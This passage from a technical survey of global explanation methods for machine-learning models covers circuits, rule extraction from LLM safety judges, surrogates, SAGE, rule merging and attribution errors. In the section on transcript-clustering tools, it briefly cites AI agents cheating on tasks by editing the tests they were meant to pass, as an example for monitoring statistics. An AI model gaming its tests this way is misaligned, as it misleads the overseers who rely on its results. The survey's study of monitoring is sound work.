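The answer also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) built a circuit for each task from the parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. This task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. However, the circuits made of large parts were hardly specific to their tasks. With one of the two attribution methods, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage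 points more than switching off another task's circuit.

The choice of attribution method affected the circuits even more than the task did. When the circuits consisted of large parts of the model, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A claim that a model "reuses the same circuit" therefore means little unless it specifies the method and the unit of analysis.

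These 2026 comparisons used models with at most about eight billion parameters. The leading models that year were far larger, and the comparisons give little indication of how well the same methods would work on them.

### GloVE: rules for a language-model judge

Companies increasingly use language models to judge text, for example to decide whether a request is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge by a set of rules, without examining its internals.

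The local method, CLoVE, explains one decision at a time. In one example, a language model acting as a judge wrongly labels "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. Another language model proposes concepts in favour of each label. LIME then finds the words that influenced the judge, such as "cut off" for harmful and "cooking" for harmless. A language model discards any concept that these words do not support. The resulting explanation is that the question was labelled harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

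GloVE combines many of these explanations as follows:

1. It makes each concept a node and places it with the other concepts that support the same label. Arrows link the BECAUSE concepts in an explanation to its DESPITE concepts.
2. It selects a cluster of similar concepts that support the same label, and a language model suggests several names for the cluster.
3. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each name. GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts imply with a probability above a set threshold.
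4. It replaces those concepts with the chosen name and redirects their arrows. It then repeats the process with another cluster.
5. It turns each remaining BECAUSE concept and its arrows into a rule.

Suppose another explanation is that a request is harmful BECAUSE it asks about making a weapon DESPITE a video-game context. GloVE might merge this with the fish example into "harmful IF violence DESPITE a harmless setting". Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves every original link. Merging can also add combinations that no local explanation contained, such as making a weapon in a cooking context.

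They tested GloVE on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, and compared it with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to important words. The table shows fidelity as the share of texts on which the rules and the judge agreed:

| Dataset | Granite, GloVE | Granite, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
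| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GloVE had higher agreement than GELPE with Granite Guardian on six of the seven datasets, but with LlamaGuard on only one. GELPE's higher agreement with LlamaGuard is partly misleading. An F1 score is low when a method handles one of the two labels badly, and on XSTest GELPE's was only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE.

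The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are also less impressive than they look, because both datasets consist of harmful requests. A rule that labelled everything harmful would agree with a competent judge almost every time. XSTest is a harder test because it includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. On XSTest, GloVE agreed with the judges only 74% and 60% of the time.

Checking the names with FactReasoner usually helped. Without this check, agreement with Granite Guardian fell from 0.88 to 0.05 on AgentHarm but rose from 0.93 to 1.00 on HarmBench. Agreement with LlamaGuard rose on OpenAIMod and XSTest. Results also varied between experiments. GloVE's agreement with Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 0.83 in the main comparison and 0.74 in this experiment, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

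The rules' robustness to rewording, which Gajcin and colleagues count as a strength, can be a weakness in an explanation. When the team surrounded OpenAIMod texts with unrelated content, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by four. If the two were about equally accurate before the change, as they were on the full dataset, they must have disagreed on at least about a third of the altered texts. Someone who relied on the rules would not have learned that unrelated text could make the judge less accurate.

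### Summarising and clustering transcripts

Transcripts can be too long and numerous for people to read, so developers use language models to sort them. Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its models, summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and names the groups. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, helps users search and cluster the transcripts of AI agents, for example to find cases where an agent cheated on a task.

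These tools provide evidence only about behaviour. A cluster of transcripts in which agents edited the tests they were supposed to pass shows that the agents did this, but not what computation produced the edits. Any reasoning the agents wrote down does not show that computation either, because it is also output.

A tool can make mistakes when it summarises a transcript, assigns it to a group or names the group, so one accuracy figure may not cover all three. A tool that sorts conversations accurately by topic may also be poor at counting rare behaviour. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 transcripts. A tool that finds 95 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest classifies about 98% of the transcripts correctly. But it flags 293 transcripts, including 198 false alarms, so its count is almost three times the true number.

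Reading the flagged transcripts would reveal the false alarms but not the five cases the tool missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone also has to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, and that sample would have to be very large because the behaviour is so rare.

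## Comparison with global surrogates and global importance scores

An analyst can also describe a whole model without explaining any single prediction, either by training a simple model to imitate it or by measuring how much its performance depends on each feature. Both methods usually take much less computation than explaining thousands of instances, so local explanations are worth the extra work only if they reveal something these methods miss.

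### Training a global surrogate

To build a global surrogate, the analyst runs the complex model $f$ on a dataset and replaces the true answers with the model's outputs. They then fit a simple model $g$, such as a linear model or a small decision tree, to those outputs. For a classifier, the surrogate's fidelity is the share of instances on which the two models agree:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\bigr].$$

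For a numerical output, the usual measure is the share of the model's variance that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output. The analyst should calculate either figure on instances that the surrogate did not see in training.

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the model, whereas accuracy measures how often predictions are correct. If a lender's model wrongly refuses nurses, a surrogate with perfect fidelity refuses them too. Fidelity should also be compared with a baseline. If the lender's model approves 80% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 0.8 but doesn't explain how the model chooses whom to approve.

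Trepan, an early surrogate method, dates from 1996. It grows a decision tree from the training data and extra random instances, all labelled by the complex model (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021, *GLocalX*). The extra instances help because the lower branches of an ordinary tree are often based on very few examples.

Surrogates involve a trade-off between fidelity and size. When Setzu and colleagues used decision trees to imitate a random forest trained on the US census data, a full tree reached a fidelity of 0.959 with 926 rules. A tree limited to four levels reached 0.935 with a reported size of 26. Few people would read 926 rules, but the smaller tree's prediction differs from the forest's for about one person in 15.

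More expressive surrogates can also be slow to fit. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, fit logical rules to neural networks that predict which recipes a person prefers. They use the same method for a global surrogate and for a local one near a particular input, changing only where they sample. The running time grows exponentially with dataset size, so they first compress the features.

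Another option is to let the surrogates leave some instances uncovered. Li and colleagues use integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to choose up to $K$ local surrogates that together cover as many instances as possible. Each surrogate must match the complex model on at least a set share of the instances near it. On health data with several classes, this gave 90% fidelity on the 40–50% of instances it covered, compared with 70% for existing global surrogates that covered every instance. A doctor would still need another explanation for the other 50–60% of patients.

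### Permutation importance and SAGE

*Permutation importance* measures how much worse a model performs when one feature becomes uninformative. The analyst shuffles that feature's column, so each instance gets a value from another instance, and runs the model again:

$$\mathrm{PI}_j=\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f(X^{(j)}),Y)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f(X),Y)\bigr].$$

Here $X^{(j)}$ is the data with column $j$ shuffled, $Y$ is the true answer and $\ell$ is the loss. The method needs only one extra pass through the data per feature.

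Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, point out that importance scores obtained by retraining a model depend on which other features are available. If two columns are identical, retraining the model without one of them does not worsen its performance, so both appear useless. If two features are informative only in combination, both appear useless when a model is trained on each one alone.

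Their method, SAGE, considers every combination. It defines the value of a set $S$ of features as the reduction in loss from knowing them:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr],$$

where $f_S$ is the model's average output given the features in $S$ and $f_\varnothing$ is its overall average. SAGE then divides the total reduction among the features using the Shapley formula.

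To estimate the scores, SAGE repeatedly picks a random instance and a random order of the features. It reveals the features one at a time, fills in the unknown ones from other instances, and records how much the loss changes at each step. It then averages these changes for each feature. Averaging the loss attributions behind the monitoring plots described earlier would give the same scores, but would require 100 to 10,000 times as many runs of the model. SAGE needs fewer runs because it never computes a full explanation of any individual instance.

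To test whether features' importance scores can be meaningfully added together, Covert and colleagues drew several thousand subsets of features, trained a new model on each, and measured how closely the models' performance correlated with the sum of their features' scores. On bank marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance, and the two methods' correlations differed by no more than 0.003 on any of the five datasets. Permutation importance, the simpler method, may therefore be good enough for ordinary tabular data. SAGE had a clearer advantage on images of handwritten digits, where permutation importance gave negative scores to many pixels in the centre.

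*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can give importance to a feature the model never uses, if it is correlated with one the model does use. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and education predicts income perfectly. Learning an applicant's education then reveals their income, so SAGE gives both features the same score. Covert and colleagues accept this and consider it desirable in some cases. However, the objection applies more to SAGE's definition than to the usual software. The software fills in missing income values from random applicants without regard to education, so revealing education doesn't change the prediction and education scores zero. This method has the usual drawback of producing unrealistic inputs.

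A feature's score is also not a direct guide to whether to keep that feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which Shapley scores are unsuitable for selecting features. The next example shows how this can happen.

### All the approaches on one function

Consider a model with two independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x_2).$$

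The output is $x_1$ when $x_2$ is positive and $-x_1$ when $x_2$ is negative. This is a smooth version of the earlier drug example, in which a higher dose helped some patients and harmed others. We assume the model is always right and the loss is squared error. The output has mean 0 and variance 1/3.

| Method | Result for $x_1$ | Result for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear surrogate | Weight 0 | Weight 0 |
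| Partial dependence | Flat line at 0 | Flat line at 0 |
| Model trained on this feature alone | Reduces loss by 0 | Reduces loss by 0 |
| Model retrained without this feature | Raises loss by 1/3 | Raises loss by 1/3 |
| Permutation importance | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| SAGE | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Individual (ICE) curves | Half rise and half fall, crossing at 0 | Steps up or down at 0 |
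| Shapley dependence plot | Two crossing lines | A wide band of dots, with colours that reverse at 0 |

The linear surrogate always predicts 0, so it explains none of the variance. A sum of one-feature curves would do no better, because the inputs are independent. By Selbæk and Hammer's theorem, the best such sum is then the sum of the partial dependence curves, which are flat.

A tree can do better by splitting at $x_2=0$ and then splitting each half at $x_1=0$, which gives four leaves with predictions of 0.5 or −0.5. The variance within each leaf is 1/12, a quarter of the original 1/3, so the tree explains 75% of the variance. Eight leaves would explain about 94%. A tree that fits a straight line in each leaf would need only the split at $x_2=0$ to reproduce the function exactly.

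Finding the four-leaf tree is harder. The usual algorithm adds whichever split reduces the squared error most, but here the average output is 0 on both sides of every possible first split, so none reduces the error. An algorithm that stops at this point returns a single leaf. In a real sample, chance differences would trigger some first split, and later splits could then capture the pattern.

How faithful a surrogate seems also depends on the measure of fidelity. If the analyst cares only about whether the output is positive, the linear rule "positive if $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 2/3" agrees with the model on two-thirds of inputs, which seems better than explaining 0% of the variance. Yet the rule implies that raising $x_1$ always moves the output towards positive, which is wrong for half of the inputs.

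The two features rightly get equal importance scores, since neither is useful without the other. But permutation importance would also give 2/3 to both features of the model $x_1+x_2$, which has no interaction. SAGE would distinguish the two models, because its scores for $x_1+x_2$ are 1/3 each. Its scores of 1/6 for the original function could still mislead someone choosing which features to keep into thinking that dropping one would lose half of the model's performance, when it would lose all of it.

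Half of the individual curves for $x_1$ rise and half fall, and colouring them by $x_2$ separates the two groups. REPID, which splits the data into groups whose curves have similar shapes, would split at $x_2=0$ first because that completely separates the rising curves from the falling ones. It succeeds where ordinary tree growing fails because it compares whole curves rather than average outputs.

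The Shapley dependence plot for $x_1$ also has two crossing lines, because each input's Shapley value is half of the output. But clustering these attributions would not reveal the two groups. The points (0.4, 0.5) and (−0.4, −0.5) both have an output of 0.4 and an attribution of 0.2 for each input, although raising $x_1$ raises the output for the first point and lowers it for the second. Whether local explanations reveal the groups therefore depends on how they are displayed.

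### GIRP: a tree of attributions

Some methods combine the two approaches by building a global tree or set of rules from local explanations. Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*, start with a table of feature attributions and grow a tree, a method they call GIRP. For each possible split on feature $j$, GIRP compares that feature's average attribution on the two sides:

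$$G=\left|\frac1{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}\phi_j^{(i)}-\frac1{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\phi_j^{(i)}\right|.$$

$L$ and $R$ are the instances on the left and right of the split. GIRP chooses the split with the highest $G$ and repeats the process on each side. It then prunes the weaker branches and uses separate data to choose the size of the tree.

In the original toy lender, income and savings tie for the first split with $G=0.5$. Suppose GIRP splits on income. Among applicants with a high income, savings contribute +0.375 or −0.375, so splitting on savings gives $G=0.75$. Among those with a low income, savings contribute +0.125 or −0.125, so the same split gives only $G=0.25$. The threefold difference matches the one in the earlier group averages, but here nobody had to choose the groups in advance.

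GIRP has the same difficulty with $x_1\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x_2)$ as ordinary tree growing. The average attribution is 0 on both sides of any first split, so $G$ is 0 and the first split depends on chance.

Yang and colleagues tried GIRP on a network that recognises rooms. They divided the photographs into objects and found that the most important objects were cabinets for kitchens, sofas for living rooms, beds for bedrooms and toilets for bathrooms. They also tried it on a random forest that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 92% accuracy. The most important words included "Posting", "Rutgers" and "com". Ribeiro and colleagues had found "Posting" in individual explanations of a similar classifier, and Yang and colleagues used GIRP's tree to confirm that such words mattered across the collection.

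A third model predicted deaths in intensive care, and GIRP's strongest split was on a recent code for convalescence and palliative care. Patients with the code had a mortality of 85.3%. Yang and colleagues consider the split sensible, but Ramadan and colleagues later identified palliative care as one of the codes that leaked the outcome. A tree can therefore look plausible even when the model it describes is of little use.

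Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GIRP has no measure of fidelity, so a reader cannot tell how much of the model's behaviour the tree leaves out.

### GLocalX: merging rules

GLocalX does measure fidelity. It starts with a rule for each explained instance, such as "if age is at least 50 and the applicant is an office clerk, deny", and merges the rules in steps:

1. It finds the two sets of rules that cover the most similar groups of instances.
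2. Where rules with the same outcome overlap, it *joins* them, widening the conditions they share and dropping the rest. Joining the rule above with "if age is at least 40, deny" gives "if age is at least 40, deny".
3. Where rules with different outcomes overlap, it keeps the one with higher fidelity and *cuts* the other back.
4. It accepts the merged set only if a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules does not get worse.
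5. It repeats these steps until no merge is acceptable, then keeps only the rules with the highest fidelity.

Cutting can remove more than the overlap. Suppose the better rule denies applicants aged 25 or over who ask for at least £10,000, and the second accepts those aged 20 or over who ask for more than £8,000. GLocalX trims each condition separately, so the second rule then covers only ages 20 to 25 and amounts from £8,000 to £10,000. Before the merge, the second rule covered a 30-year-old who asks for £9,000, but afterwards neither rule does. GLocalX gives such applicants the most common outcome.

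Setzu and colleagues compared the merged rules with trees trained directly on the complex model's outputs. The table gives fidelity, with the reported size in brackets. The support vector machine is an older kind of classifier.

| Data and model | GLocalX | Tree with four levels | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | 0.917 (1,068) |
| Census, random forest | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) | 0.959 (926) |
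| Census, support vector machine | 0.865 (10) | 0.854 (24) | 0.875 (2,956) |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.780 (30) | 0.789 (1,014) |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.906 (452) |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 0.860 (6) | 0.850 (30) | 0.875 (824) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.853 (976) |
| Credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.830 (76) |

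GLocalX had higher fidelity than the small tree in four of the eight cases and lower in the other four. Its main advantage is having fewer rules, but the reported sizes may exaggerate this. A tree with four levels of yes-or-no splits has at most 16 leaves, so a reported size of 30 probably counts more than the final rules. These results give little reason to explain thousands of instances first if a small tree is available. Merging the local rules does matter, because using all of them unmerged gave a fidelity of only 0.63 to 0.70 on the COMPAS data.

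Short rules can still be confusing. Setzu and colleagues print six rules for a COMPAS model, with a fidelity of 0.86. Three of the six cover only people already covered by a broader rule with the same outcome. Another predicts that men under 45 with at least four previous offences will not reoffend. But the people covered by the reoffending rules had 9.9 previous offences on average, compared with 2.8 for the others, so the two labels may have been swapped in print, a mistake that fidelity alone would not reveal.

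### Aggregated anchors and CFIRE

An *anchor* is a local rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. For the toy lender, "no savings" is an anchor for a refusal. The method builds an anchor by adding conditions until the model gives the same answer for, say, 90% of random instances that meet them. To get a global explanation, the analyst selects anchors that together cover as many instances as possible.

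Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) compared aggregated anchors with CFIRE, a method that builds rules from feature attributions. CFIRE lists the important features for each prediction and finds the combinations that recur often. For each combination, it draws the smallest box around the feature values of the relevant instances. If the box includes too many instances from other classes, a decision tree divides it into smaller ones. CFIRE then selects a small set of boxes that covers the class.

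The researchers tested CFIRE and anchors on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. When anchors could use only as many rules as CFIRE, they failed in 564 cases to provide a rule for every class with better-than-chance precision, while CFIRE failed in 13. Without that limit, anchors failed in 65 cases but needed 2.2 times as many rules on average.

The unlimited anchors also had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and coverage, on eight of the 14 datasets. On the HELOC credit dataset, they scored 0.89 with about 68 rules, while CFIRE scored 0.86 with 14. With the same number of rules as CFIRE, anchors scored 0.56. CFIRE is therefore the better choice for a short list of rules, but not always for the closest match. It was also much faster on data with many features. For a spam classifier with 57 features, finding the rules took about three minutes with CFIRE and two hours with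 anchors.

The rules depended on the local explanation method. For one model of blood donors, LIME led to rules about how much blood people had given and how recently they had donated. Another attribution method led to rules that also used the time since their first donation. The two sets of rules had F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895, so there was almost no reason to prefer either set for its fidelity.

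*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) builds rules for groups without computing attributions. It explains networks that classify the members of a graph, such as accounts linked by payments. The method picks typical accounts and groups each with the accounts that the network represents similarly. A language model then writes and refines a rule for each group, and the method joins the rules for each class with "or". As with GloVE's rules for a language-model judge, the wording is easy to read, but the language model's choices become part of the explanation.

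### Part-based rules for images

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, write rules for images using the names of parts. They divide a photograph into small regions and look for minimal sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of the model's score when everything else is blurred. A photograph can have several such sets. They match the photograph's regions to those of a similar photograph that a person has labelled, which turns each set into a rule such as "head, wing and beak". Finally, they build a list of rules by repeatedly adding the one that covers the most photographs not yet covered.

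For the collections of birds and cars, people had to label only 15% of the photographs. On a third collection, which already had labels for comparison, the matching named 84% of regions correctly on average. If the errors were independent, all three regions in a rule would be named correctly about 60% of the time.

Rathore and Tadepalli measure what share of new photographs the rules cover, but not the rules' fidelity. They note that the rules are not surrogates, because the same rule may hold for several classes. For example, a head, a wing and a beak may be enough for the network to recognise a bee-eater, but nearly every other bird has them too.

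They also tried rules about position, such as "head above body", and removed rules that mentioned the background because they considered them uninformative. Removing them lowered the coverage, so the network may have recognised some photographs from their background. It could also hide Clever Hans behaviour, because the source tags on horse photographs, the water around boats and the padding around aeroplanes would probably all have counted as background.

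### Global probabilistic explanations

A global explanation can also be a short list of features that together nearly determine the model's answer. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia score a set $K$ of features by the probability that two random instances get different answers even though they match on $K$:

$$\operatorname{err}(K)=P\bigl[f(x)\neq f(z)\;\big|\;x_K=z_K\bigr].$$

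For the toy lender, two random applicants get different decisions 37.5% of the time. If they have the same income, this falls to 25%, and the remaining differences come from pairs of high-income applicants with different savings. If they match on both features, it falls to zero.

Searching for a good set by adding one feature at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the error most, fails when features help only in combination. Suppose a model outputs only whether $x_1\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x_2)$ is positive. Knowing the signs of both inputs reduces the error to zero, but knowing only one leaves it at 50%, so the search finds no improvement from adding either feature first.

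Koriche and Bounia instead write the model's output, coded as +1 or −1, as a weighted sum of standard patterns. Each pattern involves a particular set of features, and the squared weights add up to 1. They prove that

$$\operatorname{err}(K)=\tfrac12\bigl(1-W_K\bigr),$$

where $W_K$ is the total squared weight of the patterns that involve only features in $K$. In the example, all the weight is on the pattern that combines both signs. Their algorithm queries the model to find the patterns with large weights, discards features that contribute little, and tries every small set of the remaining ones. With high probability, the result is within a chosen margin of the best possible set.

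On artificial functions of this kind, the new algorithm found the best set in all 130 runs. The step-by-step search found it in seven of 120 runs with at least two relevant features. The difference was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real datasets. The new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the step-by-step search in 211, but the latter's error was never more than 0.018 above the minimum. With five features, the new algorithm took between four and 41 minutes on the datasets with times reported in the paper's main comparison, and the step-by-step search took less than a second. Most users would probably lose little by choosing the step-by-step search.

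For a network that evaluated noughts-and-crosses positions, the best three features were the centre and two corners. Two positions that matched on these squares still got different answers 33% of the time. The list also doesn't show whether a cross in the centre makes a win more or less likely, so it reveals less about how the model works than a tree or a response curve would.

The method assumes that features are independent and have only a few possible values. The researchers reduced every real feature to two values. With about 60 features, the search took several hours and no feature passed the filter.

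### What each approach shows, hides and costs

| Approach | Shows | Hides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | Average direction of each feature's effect | Interactions and effects that cancel out | One model run per instance |
| Tree surrogate | Conditions that lead to each output, with measurable fidelity | Behaviour that a readable tree leaves out | One model run per instance; often hundreds of rules for high fidelity |
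| Permutation importance | Performance lost when a feature is shuffled | Direction, interactions and which instances are affected | One pass through the data per feature |
| SAGE | Each feature's share of the model's performance | Direction and which instances are affected | Many model runs, but far fewer than explaining every instance |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | Average size of each feature's contribution | Direction, interactions and large effects on a few instances | A local explanation for every instance |
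| Partial dependence | Average response to one feature | Opposite effects that cancel out | One model run per instance and trial value |
| Individual curves | Each instance's response, including crossing patterns | The cause of the crossing, until someone colours or splits the curves | The same runs as partial dependence; one chart per feature |
| Shapley dependence plots | How a feature's contribution varies between instances | Effects of changing a feature for one instance | A local explanation for every instance; one chart per feature |
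| GIRP | Groups in which a feature's contribution differs | How much of the model the tree misses | A local explanation for every instance |
| GLocalX | A few rules with measured fidelity | Exceptions lost when rules are joined or cut | A local rule for every instance, then repeated merging |
| Aggregated anchors | Conditions that nearly guarantee an output | Instances and classes that the chosen rules do not cover | Up to hours of computing when there are many features |
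| CFIRE | Short rules for recurring combinations of features | Other rules that fit about equally well | Attributions for every instance, usually from several methods |
| Part-based image rules | Named parts that are enough for a prediction | What distinguishes similar classes; background cues if removed | Labelling some images by hand and searching each image |
| Global probabilistic explanations | A small set of features that nearly determines the output | Which values lead to which output | Minutes to hours for the new algorithm; under a second for the simple search |

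## When the individual explanations are wrong

A global picture built from attributions inherits their errors. Combining thousands of attributions removes some of these errors, leaves others unchanged and makes a few worse. To see which, suppose that the software estimates the contribution of feature $j$ to the prediction for instance $i$ as

$$\hat\phi_j^{(i)}=\phi_j^{(i)}+b_j+\varepsilon_j^{(i)}.$$

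Here $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the correct value, $b_j$ is *bias* and $\varepsilon_j^{(i)}$ is *noise*. Noise is random error that would average out over repeated runs, such as the error that arises when the software tries only a random selection of feature subsets. Bias is the error that would remain however many runs were averaged.

### What averaging does to errors

Suppose each attribution has a bias of 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise is independent between instances, averaging 10,000 attributions shrinks the noise's standard deviation to $0.1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.001$, but the average is still biased upward by 0.05.

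The usual importance ranking averages absolute values, so positive and negative noise cannot cancel. For an irrelevant feature with no bias and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb E|\varepsilon|=s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8s.$$

Features that do matter gain less:

| True attribution, the same for every instance | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80$s$ |
| 0.5$s$ | 0.90$s$ |
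| $s$ | 1.17$s$ |
| 2$s$ | 2.02$s$ |
| 3$s$ | 3.00$s$ |

The ranking can change if some features have noisier attributions than others. An irrelevant feature with noise of 0.1 scores 0.08 and outranks a feature that contributes exactly 0.05 to every prediction. Explaining more instances does not help, because the irrelevant feature's score converges to 0.08. The analyst can instead reduce the noise in each explanation, and using four times as many samples per explanation will usually halve it. Another option is to compute each explanation twice with independent samples, multiply the two estimates and average the products. The noise then cancels, and if there is no bias the result is the average squared attribution.

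A better algorithm helps little when the outputs it uses are very noisy. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) compared several algorithms that estimated Shapley values from average outputs $v(S)$ with added noise. The paper's own algorithm was the most accurate at low and moderate noise, but at the highest levels it had little or no advantage over the next-best algorithm. On the iris data, which has so few features that the algorithms could try every subset, all of the error came from the noise.

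Researchers who use attributions to study the world, and not just the model, face another source of bias. A doctor may want to know which characteristics affect a patient's response to a drug, but the model only estimates that relationship. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that the model's errors generally bias averages of absolute or squared Shapley values, so ordinary confidence intervals around them are unreliable. The paper derives correction terms that remove most of this bias. These corrections require a smooth function, so the paper first rounds off the absolute value function's sharp corner at zero.

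### Suppressor variables

An attribution can be exact and still mislead. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. The carbohydrate averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. What patients eat that morning has no connection with whether they have it.

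For patients with a reading of 129, these figures give:

| Carbohydrate | Probability of diabetes | Shapley value of carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 91% | +0.38 |
| 60 | 15% | 0 |
| 85 | 0.3% | −0.07 |

When a large breakfast explains a high blood sugar reading, diabetes becomes unlikely. Carbohydrate intake is a *suppressor* variable, which carries no information about the target on its own but helps the model remove unwanted variation from another feature. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that parts of a photograph's background that show the lighting can play the same role.

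The Shapley values in the table are faithful to the model, because a good model has to account for the size of the breakfast when using the reading. But it would be wrong to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, or to list carbohydrate as a risk factor because it ranks high in importance. Explaining the predictions for more patients would not correct either mistake.

Martin and Haufe propose changing the calculation so that it measures what happens when someone *sets* the other features instead of observing them. If a laboratory could fix a patient's glucose at 129, the reading would no longer be evidence of diabetes, and knowing how much carbohydrate the patient ate at breakfast would not help interpret it, so carbohydrate scores zero. The method requires a causal diagram of the data, which analysts often do not have. Measuring each feature on its own also gives carbohydrate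 a score of zero and needs no diagram, but it misses features that are informative only in combination.

### Watermarks that a network has not learned to use

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested why heatmaps highlight some parts of an image. A highlighted part might be informative about the label, but it might also be a suppressor, be new to the network or stand out visually. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using three versions of a dataset with 4,800 photographs of each. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative but could act as a suppressor. The third had no watermarks.

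The researchers then added the watermark to the test photographs and applied five attribution methods. The watermark received about twice the image's average importance whichever version the network had learned from, while the same area received about the average when the watermark was absent. If heatmaps mainly reflected what a network had learned, the watermark should have received much more importance when it had been a useful cue than when it had not.

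The presence of a watermark in a test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been useful or uninformative during training explained only 2–3%. An edge-detecting filter that used no network produced similar pictures. Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mainly reflected how much the watermark stood out.

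Yet the networks had learned different things. Those trained on images where the watermark matched the animal had an AUC of 0.92, which fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched. Those trained with watermarks on half of each class had an AUC of 0.89 in both tests.

Some of the importance attributed to the watermark may be real for networks that had never seen one, since adding it to half of the test photographs lowered their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87. Clark and colleagues also tested only one kind of network, with the attribution methods at their default settings. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who clusters heatmaps, because photographs with a watermark could form a clear group even if the network did not treat the watermark as a sign of either class. The horse classifier's source tag remains a convincing case because removing and inserting it changed the predictions.

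### Baselines and missing features

Most attributions compare an instance with something else, and the choice of comparison can change the result. Suppose a linear model adds 0.2 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns £30,000, income contributes +6 compared with someone who earns nothing and −4 compared with someone who earns £50,000. Both figures are exact, but readers can't interpret a chart that doesn't state the comparison.

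*Integrated Gradients*, a common method for neural networks, makes this comparison explicit. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the instance $x$ and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

If the baseline is a black image, $x_j-x'_j$ is zero for every black pixel, so the method gives black pixels no credit even if the model depends on them. Clark and colleagues showed how much such numerical conventions matter by reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and light ones had low values. The photographs contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with three of the five methods, including Integrated Gradients, the watermark now usually received less importance than the same area without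 it.

Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in the features it treats as unknown. The original SHAP paper took the known features into account, but Whitehouse and colleagues note that the most popular software now ignores the known features and so runs the model on impossible inputs.

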